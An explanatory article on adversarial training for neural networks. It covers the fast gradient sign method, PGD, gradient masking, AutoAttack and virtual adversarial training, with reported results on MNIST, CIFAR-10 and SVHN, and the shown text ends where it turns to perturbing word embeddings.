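# Adversarial training on embeddings: from virtual adversarial training to vision-language models

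## What is a worst-case perturbation, and how is a network trained on it?

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that have been slightly changed to make it fail. An optimisation procedure picks each change to raise the network's error as much as a fixed limit allows, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, then extended it to text and to models that handle images and text together by changing the vectors of numbers that represent words and images inside the network. Some researchers want a network that resists attackers who tamper with its inputs, while others use the altered inputs as extra training data to improve accuracy on ordinary data. These aims require different measurements, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

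An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network get it wrong. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect and coined the name. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change that would alter a classifier's answer, and the changes they found were nearly invisible. They also proposed adding such examples to the training data, but their search was so slow that this was almost impossible on large datasets.

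A classifier takes a vector of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a probability for each possible label. Text is not numerical, so a language model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. The term also covers vectors that represent a region of an image or a whole input. A perturbation δ is a small vector added to an input or an embedding, and its size is measured by a norm. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number, while the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.25 to every pixel of a 28 × 28 image gives a perturbation of size 0.25 in the max norm and 7 in the Euclidean norm. The radius ε is the largest size a perturbation may have, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing which norm is used.

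Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as a network with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y for input x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to adjust them. The same calculation yields the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Some methods compare two predictions with each other instead of comparing a prediction with a label. They use the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and about 0.23 when p is 90/10 and q is 60/40.

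Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each input within a stated radius. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and the true figure can be lower than the published one but not higher.

### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign step

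Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. If no single input may change by more than ε, the attacker can increase the score most by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δ = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then shifts by ε·m·n.

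If a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a worst-case perturbation moves the score by 0.001 per input, all in the same direction, for a total shift of 1.0. If the sign of each 0.01 change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows with its square root. The worst-case shift is therefore about 32 times larger for 1,000 inputs, and would be close to 390 times larger for a photograph with 150,000 numbers. This is why a network can classify images with random noise correctly and still fail on a perturbation that is no larger at any pixel.

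Deep networks are not linear, but close to a given input their loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL.

The gradient now occupies the place that the weights held before, and the same reasoning gives the worst perturbation under the max norm:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per input, whereas the earlier search needed a full optimisation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) solves the same approximate problem for other norms. Under the Euclidean norm, the worst step is ε·∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient instead of moving them all equally far. The paper also shows that training on the worst step roughly amounts to penalising the size of the input gradient, which pushes the network towards a loss that is flat around each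 training example.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the single step on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network built from piecewise linear units, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The images are almost pure black and white, and people still read the perturbed digits easily even though ε is a quarter of the pixel range.

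The success of such a crude step supports the linear account. A radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre, provides further support. It still misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. The linear account is still an approximation, and later experiments on gradient masking showed that training can make it a poor one.

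### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

To train against worst-case perturbations, one puts the attack inside the training loop. Lyu and colleagues had already written this as a min-max problem in 2015, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of their method:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

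The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this perturbation. If training could bring the inner maximum close to zero for every input, no attack within the radius would succeed, whatever method the attacker used. The objective therefore covers all allowed perturbations. The fast gradient sign method is one way to approximate the inner maximisation; it takes little compute but is rather rough.

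Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more thorough inner search. (It climbs the loss, despite the name.) It starts from a random point within the radius and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is a small step size and Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Consider one pixel whose original brightness is 0.40 and which earlier steps have moved to 0.695. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current, already perturbed image. If the entry for this pixel is positive, the step takes it to 0.705, and since the radius allows nothing above 0.70, the projection sets it back to 0.70. If the entry is negative, the pixel moves to 0.685 and stays there. Every other pixel moves in the same way at the same time, after which the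 algorithm computes a fresh gradient. Because it looks again after each small move, PGD can follow a loss surface that bends, where a single long step would go astray.

After the last step, training proceeds as usual, except that the weights are updated using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image rather than the original. This needs justification because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that the gradient taken at the inner maximum is still a valid direction for lowering the min-max objective. Its assumptions do not strictly hold here, because common network components have kinks where no gradient exists and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

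They also examined whether the inner search could be missing a much worse perturbation. For individual images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the radius. The searches ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture is about typical loss surfaces, and isolated worse perturbations could still exist.

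A better search takes more computation. One-step training requires roughly twice the computation of ordinary training, as Lyu and colleagues note, because each input needs one additional gradient. With forty steps, each input needs forty additional gradients. Much of the later work on language models is about reducing this number.

### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

A weak inner search can produce a network that looks robust but isn't. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this happens when training uses a single step. Training is meant to make the network flat around its training examples, but the network can reach an equally low training loss by becoming sharply curved right beside them. The gradient then points in an unhelpful direction, and the single step lands on a harmless perturbation. In this situation, called gradient masking,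 damaging perturbations still exist within the radius, but the local gradient does not lead to them.

In their MNIST experiments, the one-step perturbation initially raised the loss of a small convolutional network to about 25% of the level that a strong multi-step attack reached. After one-step adversarial training, this share was 0%. The trained network's error was 3.7% on its own one-step examples but 29.3% on one-step examples computed on a different, undefended network, because training had made the attack less effective when computed on the network itself. Adding a small random move before the single step did not fix this. A network trained that way was over 90% accurate on the perturbations it had trained on but 18.0% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples at a large radius had no robustness to PGD.

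Masking can also arise from the arithmetic of the loss, without any curved surface. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has an input gradient that shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct label approaches one. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but pushes the probabilities so close to zero and one that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence of this kind. A PGD-style attack on its cross-entropy loss left 79.67% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores left 41.16%.

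In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and their attacks did not refute its claims.

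They also listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients succeed more often than attacks that use them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no effective limit on its radius still fails on some inputs.

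The last symptom is easy to check, since an attacker who may change every pixel to any value should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an image classifier that kept 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with this freedom, which means that the attack was failing, not that the classifier was robust. The checklist is useful for detecting masking, but it can't rule masking out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that no masking was present, although some cases of masking do not show them.

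AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 work, replaces hand-tuned tests with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and resume from the best point found so far. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An input counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error.

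AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. By contrast, the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%. Training with a strong inner search seems to produce robustness that holds up under strong attacks. AutoAttack has since become a common test for defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models.

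Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a later case supports this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that adds random changes to each image and combines the predictions of many internal layers. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then adapted the attack to the defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws and searching on a copy of the model without the combining step that masked the gradients. Robust accuracy fell to about 11%. The attacker's code needs checking too, because a bug in an earlier version of their evaluation had let perturbations exceed the permitted radius.

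### The first results on handwritten digits

The experiments that made adversarial training practical came before all of these tests, and their two main findings have aged differently. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to the clean image and its one-step perturbed copy:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), y).

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training, so that the examples always targeted the current version of the network.

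Error on the ordinary test set fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of only ten digits out of 10,000, which proves little on its own. The evidence from a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, is stronger. Without adversarial examples, it overfitted slightly and had 1.14% error. With adversarial training, the error averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. Part of this improvement may come from a change in procedure, because Goodfellow and colleagues also began using the error on perturbed validation images to decide how long to train. The result was the best reported at the time for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though statistically no better than the 0.79% of a rival method. The gain in clean accuracy was small, but little error remained to remove on this dataset. Measuring this gain does not require an attack, so a stronger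 attack developed later cannot invalidate it.

The robustness result is larger but less certain. Adversarial training reduced error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks were trained on random noise to test whether any perturbation of the same size would work as well. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel gave an error of 86.2% on the adversarial examples, and adding noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Training on noise made little difference, as the linear argument predicts, because a random perturbation rarely lines up with the gradient and so rarely produces a difficult training example.

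The comparison with noise is convincing, but the 17.9% error rate needs more caution because it covers only one-step perturbations of the kind the network had trained on. Examples computed on the old, undefended network gave the new one an error rate of 19.6%, slightly above the 17.9% from examples computed on the new network itself. Tramèr and colleagues later cited this gap as an early hint that such networks remain vulnerable to examples computed on other networks. When the new network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

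### Three choices behind the later methods

Later adversarial training methods keep the min-max objective and differ mainly in where they add the perturbation, which loss the perturbation maximises, and how large it may be.

The perturbation can be applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbing hidden layers regularised their network best. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input was usually better when a network can make its activations so large that the perturbation no longer matters, and their best results with hidden layers never involved perturbing the last hidden layer. The choice of location matters more for text, because the embeddings are the first continuous values in a language model that a gradient step can change.

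All the methods described so far choose perturbations that raise the loss on the correct label, so they need labelled data. One can instead choose a perturbation without labels by finding the one that moves the network's prediction furthest, in KL divergence, from its prediction on the clean input.

The size of the perturbation is the hardest choice to justify. A guarantee within one radius and norm does not cover changes outside them. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before running a multi-step attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 65%. Images have some external reference points for choosing a size. A standard 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, and an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out about a paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε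 = 0.7. Embeddings have no comparable reference points, because their coordinates have no fixed units and nobody can look at a perturbed vector and judge whether it still stands for the same word.

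## How does virtual adversarial training work without labels?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) finds the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, then trains the network to give the same prediction with and without it. Neither step needs a label, so VAT suits semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, while labelling them usually takes human work. VAT was designed to lower error on ordinary inputs, and nearly all of the original experiments measure clean accuracy.

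### Local distributional smoothness

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, started from the assumption that a good model's output changes smoothly with its input. To measure this, let p(x) be the network's predicted probabilities for input x, and let

D(δ) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

be the distance between the predictions with and without the perturbation δ. Local distributional smoothness (LDS) at x is the largest value that D reaches when the Euclidean norm of δ is at most ε. The 2015 paper put a minus sign in front, so that a higher value meant a smoother model. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, dropped the minus sign, so despite its name the quantity is now a penalty. It is zero when no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction.

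VAT adds this penalty to the usual loss and minimises

average over labelled (x, y) of L(θ, x, y) + α · average over all x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x; θ̂) ‖ p(x + δ; θ) ) ].

Only the first term needs labels. The second uses both labelled and unlabelled inputs, and α sets its weight. Here θ̂ is the model's current parameters, held fixed, so the clean prediction is a constant target and each update moves only the perturbed prediction towards it. In the 2015 experiments, fixing the target gave lower test error than letting both predictions move.

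The penalty is largest near a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, because a small perturbation there can alter the prediction a great deal. Deep inside a region the network labels with near certainty, no perturbation within the radius has much effect. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the boundary into a region that contains no data. If the classes form clusters with gaps between them, all the points in a cluster end up with the label of the few labelled examples inside it. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After ten updates the boundary still ran through the data, and further training moved it into the gap.

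The penalty does not check whether the clean prediction is correct. A network that gives every input the same probabilities has a penalty of zero, and only the labelled loss rules this out. If the network misclassifies an unlabelled image, VAT trains it to misclassify nearby images too. The 2017 paper justifies using the model's predictions in place of the true ones on the grounds that the two should be close when there are many labelled examples. This justification is weakest when labels are scarce, which is when VAT is supposed to help most. The method then depends on the classes forming separate clusters.

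### How the search finds the worst direction

A single gradient step from the clean input, as in the fast gradient sign method, fails for VAT. At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so D is zero, the lowest value a KL divergence can take. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so the gradient of D gives no direction for the step.

The next term in the Taylor expansion has to supply the direction:

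D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0, which describes how steeply D curves upwards in each direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction that multiplication by H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. D rises fastest along the eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The worst perturbation is therefore approximately εu, where the divergence is about ½ε²λ₁.

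Computing H directly would be too expensive. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so H would have more than nine million entries for each image, and the cost of finding its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. VAT uses a standard shortcut called power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction d and scale it to length one.
2. Multiply d by H and scale the result back to length one.
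3. Repeat step 2 until it has run K times.
4. Multiply the final direction by ε.

Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u by λ₁ and every other part by a smaller factor, so d turns towards u. It turns quickly if λ₁ is much larger than the second eigenvalue. The procedure fails if the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to u, but a randomly drawn direction almost never is.

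Step 2 can be done without computing H. Because the gradient of D is zero at δ = 0, the gradient a tiny distance ξ away, at δ = ξd, is approximately ξHd. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth. One pass of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives this vector, and rescaling it to length one removes the factor ξ. With K = 1, the whole search is to nudge the input by a tiny random amount, compute the gradient of the divergence there, and take a step of length ε along that gradient. The formula closely resembles the Euclidean worst step for a labelled loss, with the nudge added because the gradient is zero at the original input.

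A training update takes K + 2 backpropagations: K for the search, one for the labelled loss and one for the penalty. With one search iteration (K = 1), VAT needs about three times the computation of ordinary training. The update treats δ as a constant to keep computation this low, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. The 2015 paper reports that including this dependence made the gradient so unstable that the regularisation stopped working.

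On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, more iterations did not reduce test error, which was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The divergence the search found rose sharply from zero iterations to one, then levelled off. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second in their networks, but warn that this may not hold for other data or models.

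### A worked example

Take a logistic model with two inputs and two classes, which gives the first class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), with weights w = (3, 4). Consider a point where this probability is 0.5, and set ε = 0.1. For a model of this kind with probability p, the Hessian is p(1 − p)·wwᵀ, which here is

H = 0.25 × [[9, 12], [12, 16]] = [[2.25, 3], [3, 4]].

The power iteration starts from d = (1, 0). Multiplying by H gives (2.25, 3), a vector of length 3.75, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction of the weights, which changes the score fastest. The perturbation is therefore (0.06, 0.08). One iteration finds the exact answer because the second eigenvalue is zero.

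The largest eigenvalue is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, so the quadratic formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 6.25, or about 0.031. The perturbation raises the score by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, which moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.622. Calculating the KL divergence directly from these two predictions also gives about 0.031.

A perturbation of the same length in a random direction produces half as much divergence on average. The perpendicular perturbation (0.08, −0.06) produces none, because its two effects on the score cancel. VAT penalizes points near a boundary more strongly because the same perturbation causes more divergence there. Where the model gives the first class a probability of 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the worst-case divergence is about 0.0012, some 25 times smaller.

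The VAT penalty depends only on the model's predictions, whereas a penalty on large weights depends on how the model is parameterised. The two have the same form for linear regression, as the 2015 paper shows, and in the example the divergence also grows with the squared length of w. But if the same regression used the cubes of its parameters as coefficients, a penalty on the squared parameters would favour different solutions, while the VAT penalty for the same predictions would not change. This makes the strength of VAT easier to control in a deep network, where the effect of one layer's weights depends on all the others.

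### Why the worst direction beats random noise

A simpler way to encourage smoothness is to add random noise to each input and train the model to give the same prediction. Miyato and colleagues call this random perturbation training. It is VAT with K = 0, so it scales the random starting direction to ε and skips the search. Since nothing else changes, it is a good control for measuring how much the search helps.

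In the quadratic approximation, VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while random noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of input dimensions. For a classifier with ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues are nonzero, because ten probabilities that add to one can vary in only nine independent ways. A small random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input dimensions, therefore produces on average at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the worst-case divergence.

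A larger radius can make up for this, and in the fully labelled MNIST comparison the search for the best radius went up to 50 for random noise but only 5 for VAT. Noise still did worse, possibly because it makes learning less stable. A new random direction at every update adds variance to the gradient, and on MNIST the relative spread of the gradient reached three times that of VAT. Averaging nine random perturbations reduces this spread by a factor of three, so Miyato and colleagues ran random perturbation training with nine draws per update. They also tuned α to 7 for noise and left it at 1 for VAT, but VAT still performed better.

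Variance therefore can't explain all of VAT's advantage over random noise. The rest probably comes from VAT choosing the perturbation that changes the prediction most. When a model is more sensitive in some directions around an input than in others, VAT concentrates on smoothing the prediction in the most sensitive direction, while random noise also smooths it in directions where it hardly changed.

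When the radius ε is small, the weighted penalty is approximately ½αε²λ₁, so doubling ε has about the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their benchmark runs and tuned only ε. At larger radii, the approximation no longer holds and the two settings are not interchangeable, because ε also determines which inputs must receive similar predictions.

The radius that gives the best accuracy can be large. On CIFAR-10, the radius with the lowest validation error made images almost unrecognisable. At larger radii, error rose again because the network was learning to keep its predictions constant over images unlike any in the data. The radius was chosen for accuracy, not to match what an attacker could do unnoticed. Its value also depends on how the images are scaled before training. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and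 colleagues, 2018) re-evaluated the method using ε = 6.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and attributes the gap to different preprocessing.

### Results on images

The 2017 experiments compare VAT with random perturbations on three datasets. Both methods used the same network in each row of this table.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, random perturbations | Test error, VAT |
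|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |

With all the MNIST labels, the same network without any perturbations had an error of 1.11%, so random noise alone brought more than half of VAT's improvement. Labelled adversarial training with a Euclidean radius reached 0.71%. VAT misclassified seven fewer digits in 10,000, which is not much more than the variation between runs, but the label-free perturbation did at least as well even when every label was available. On CIFAR-10 with all labels, the network had 6.67% error with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and 5.81% with VAT. DenseNet, a much deeper network, had reached 3.46%, so architecture mattered more than this form of regularisation.

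The search matters most when labels are scarce. With 100 MNIST labels, random perturbations gave 6.81% error, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points between runs, whereas VAT gave 1.36% with a standard deviation of 0.03. Beyond the 100 training labels, the experiment used a separate set of 1,000 labelled digits to choose the settings. Some methods that also model the distribution of the images had lower error than VAT, and the best reached 0.93%.

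CIFAR-10 is a harder test because photographs of the same kind of object can differ greatly. On a small convolutional network with 4,000 labels, error was 3.7 percentage points lower with VAT than with random noise. A larger network trained with VAT had 14.18% error, which fell to 13.15% with a second penalty, entropy minimisation. On SVHN, the larger network had 5.77% error with VAT alone and 4.28% with both penalties.

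Entropy minimisation encourages confident predictions on unlabelled data by adding each prediction's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to the loss. The entropy is about 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 prediction. The penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, and it works poorly on its own. Oliver and colleagues show why with a two-dimensional dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. The network made extremely confident predictions everywhere, but its boundary wound between individual data points and cut through both crescents. VAT penalises a boundary that passes this close to the data, which probably explains why the two penalties work well together.

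Miyato and colleagues also combined VAT with data augmentation, which changes training images in ways that should not affect their labels. They shifted the images slightly and, on CIFAR-10, also flipped them from left to right. This lowered VAT's error on CIFAR-10 from 14.18% to 11.36%. Adding entropy minimisation reduced it to 10.55%, the best published result at the time. VAT and augmentation therefore each provided a benefit that the other did not. Later methods built mainly on augmentation.

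### What the robustness test measured

In the 2017 paper's only test of resistance to perturbations, Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and another without it. For each image, they computed a VAT perturbation on each network, then gave both perturbed images to both networks. They repeated this over a range of radii. Perturbations with a Euclidean norm of about 0.1 were barely visible, while those with a norm of about 1 badly distorted the image but left it recognisable. At a norm of around 1, the network trained with VAT made far fewer mistakes than the other network, whichever network the perturbation was computed on.

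That last comparison is less vulnerable to gradient masking because the perturbations did not come from the defended network. It is still a mild test, since the perturbations were of the type the network had trained on, and the search for them relies on the curvature of the divergence right beside the clean image. The evaluation included no multi-step attack, such as PGD, to raise the loss on the correct label, and no gradient-free attack to check whether the search had missed a worse perturbation. The results support smoother behaviour under VAT perturbations, but they do not establish robust accuracy in the sense used for PGD-trained networks. TRADES, a later loss, also compares clean and perturbed predictions, but its purpose is to train robust classifiers.

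### A fairer comparison

Published results for semi-supervised methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main methods on a single network and used 1,000 trials to tune the settings of each method and of a baseline trained only on the labelled images. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the baseline had 20.26% error, while VAT had 13.86%, or 13.13% with entropy minimisation. The closest competitor, at 15.87%, was Mean Teacher, which trains a network to match the outputs of a running average of its past versions. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, VAT and Mean Teacher were nearly equal at 5.63% and 5.65%, compared with 12.83% for the baseline.

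VAT therefore kept its lead under equal conditions, but unlabelled data in general helped less than earlier results had suggested. The Π-Model, which trains a network to make consistent predictions under random changes such as noise and shifts, had originally appeared to cut CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a well-tuned baseline, error fell from 20.26% to 16.37%, so much of the original gain came from comparison with a weak baseline.

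Alternatives without unlabelled data were also competitive. A larger, heavily regularised network trained on just the 4,000 labelled images had an error of 13.4%. Training the shared network first on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and then on the 4,000 images gave an error of 12.09%, or 12.91% after removing the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. Both figures are lower than VAT's best result on the same network, so a large, related labelled dataset can be more useful than unlabelled images. Pretraining on ImageNet did not work for SVHN, whose house numbers have little in common with ImageNet photographs.

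Oliver and colleagues also tested unlabelled images that did not match the task. The network had to distinguish six kinds of animal, while some or all of the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as ships and trucks. Unlabelled data from the wrong classes could make the methods perform worse than the baseline that ignored it, although the researchers did not retune the settings for this experiment. This is unsurprising for VAT, because its penalty still pushes the network toward a stable prediction around an image of a truck, which has no correct label among the six animals.

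They also questioned how researchers choose settings like ε. The standard SVHN benchmark allows 1,000 labels for training but comes with about 7,000 labelled validation images. A real project with few labels would not have such a large validation set, or would use most of it for training. Measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples by a standard bound, and the methods often differed by one point or less. VAT has few settings to tune, which helps, but tuning the most important one still requires labelled data.

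### Why augmentation overtook VAT

Later methods addressed a weakness in the shape of the allowed region. Suzuki and Sato (2019), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that a ball of radius ε around an image takes no account of how images vary. For example, a photograph shifted by a few pixels shows the same object but may be very far from the original in Euclidean distance. If two images of the same class are more than 2ε apart, their balls don't touch, and the penalty does not directly tie their predictions together. Increasing ε closes the gap but may push perturbed images across the true class boundary.

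Their remedy applies VAT's search to the parameters of a transformation, such as an affine change, a smooth warp or a change of colour balance. Power iteration finds the transformation that alters the prediction most within a limit. VAT is the special case in which the transformation adds a vector to the image. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this method had lower error than VAT and the other methods they compared.

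*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) replaces the worst-case search with random distortions that people designed to leave the object recognisable. The network first predicts the class of a lightly changed copy of each unlabelled image, which is shifted and perhaps flipped. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes a temporary label. The network then has to predict that label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image, which may have altered colours, a rotation and a blanked-out square.

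VAT is much less accurate than later methods based on augmentation, especially with few labels. *MixMatch* (2019) reports that VAT had 11.05% error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 36.03% with 250, while MixMatch had 6.24% and 11.08%. FixMatch, which came later, had 4.26% and 5.07%. Its error with 250 labels was close to the 4.13% that the MixMatch network achieved when trained on all 50,000. The FixMatch network trained with strong augmentation on 250 labelled images and no unlabelled data had 39.12% error, only about three points worse than VAT.

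Sohn and colleagues also tested FixMatch with VAT perturbations in place of its strong augmentation. With 250 labels the error was 32.26%, against 36.03% for ordinary VAT and 5.07% for regular FixMatch. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of perturbation, which reduced the error by about 27 points, while the rest of the procedure reduced it by about four. The VAT version used a different confidence threshold, 0.5, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. For photographs, knowing which changes preserve the label helped far more than searching precisely among small changes.

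By 2024, papers in this literature mainly used VAT as an older method for comparison. *RegMixMatch* (2024) lists its error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels as 74.66%, compared with 4.91% for a method from 2023 and 90% for random guessing. With 4,000 labels, VAT has 10.51% error and the 2023 method has 4.04%. The gap varies between experiments. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) reports 31.49% error for VAT, which is better than MixMatch at 37.68% but well behind the best method at 19.26%.

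*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) adapted VAT's search for the worst direction to a task without labels, training image generators. These generators learn from a second network, the critic, which scores real and generated images. The difference between the critic's scores for two images must not exceed the distance between the images. Earlier attempts to enforce this limit directly on randomly chosen pairs had failed on realistic data. Terjék hypothesized that random pairs rarely come close to the worst violation, so he used power iteration to find perturbations that violate the limit more strongly. Penalizing these violations worked, and the image quality scores on CIFAR-10 were among the best at the time.

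VAT also requires no knowledge of what the data represent. FixMatch depends on image distortions that people have designed and checked, and Sohn and colleagues note that each new kind of data needs its own augmentation strategy. VAT needs only a continuous input and a gradient to compute its perturbation, so researchers could apply it to text by perturbing word embeddings.

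## Why perturb word vectors and not words?

VAT makes small changes to its input, which isn't possible with discrete words. The simplest way to represent words as numbers is with one-hot vectors. In a vocabulary of 87,000 words, each word becomes a list of 87,000 numbers, all zero except for a one in that word's position. Any two different words are √2 apart in Euclidean distance, whether they are synonyms or opposites, so a neighborhood around a word contains no other words until its radius reaches √2, when it contains the whole vocabulary. A gradient step away from "good" produces a mixture, such as 0.9 in one position and 0.1 in another, that doesn't represent any word.

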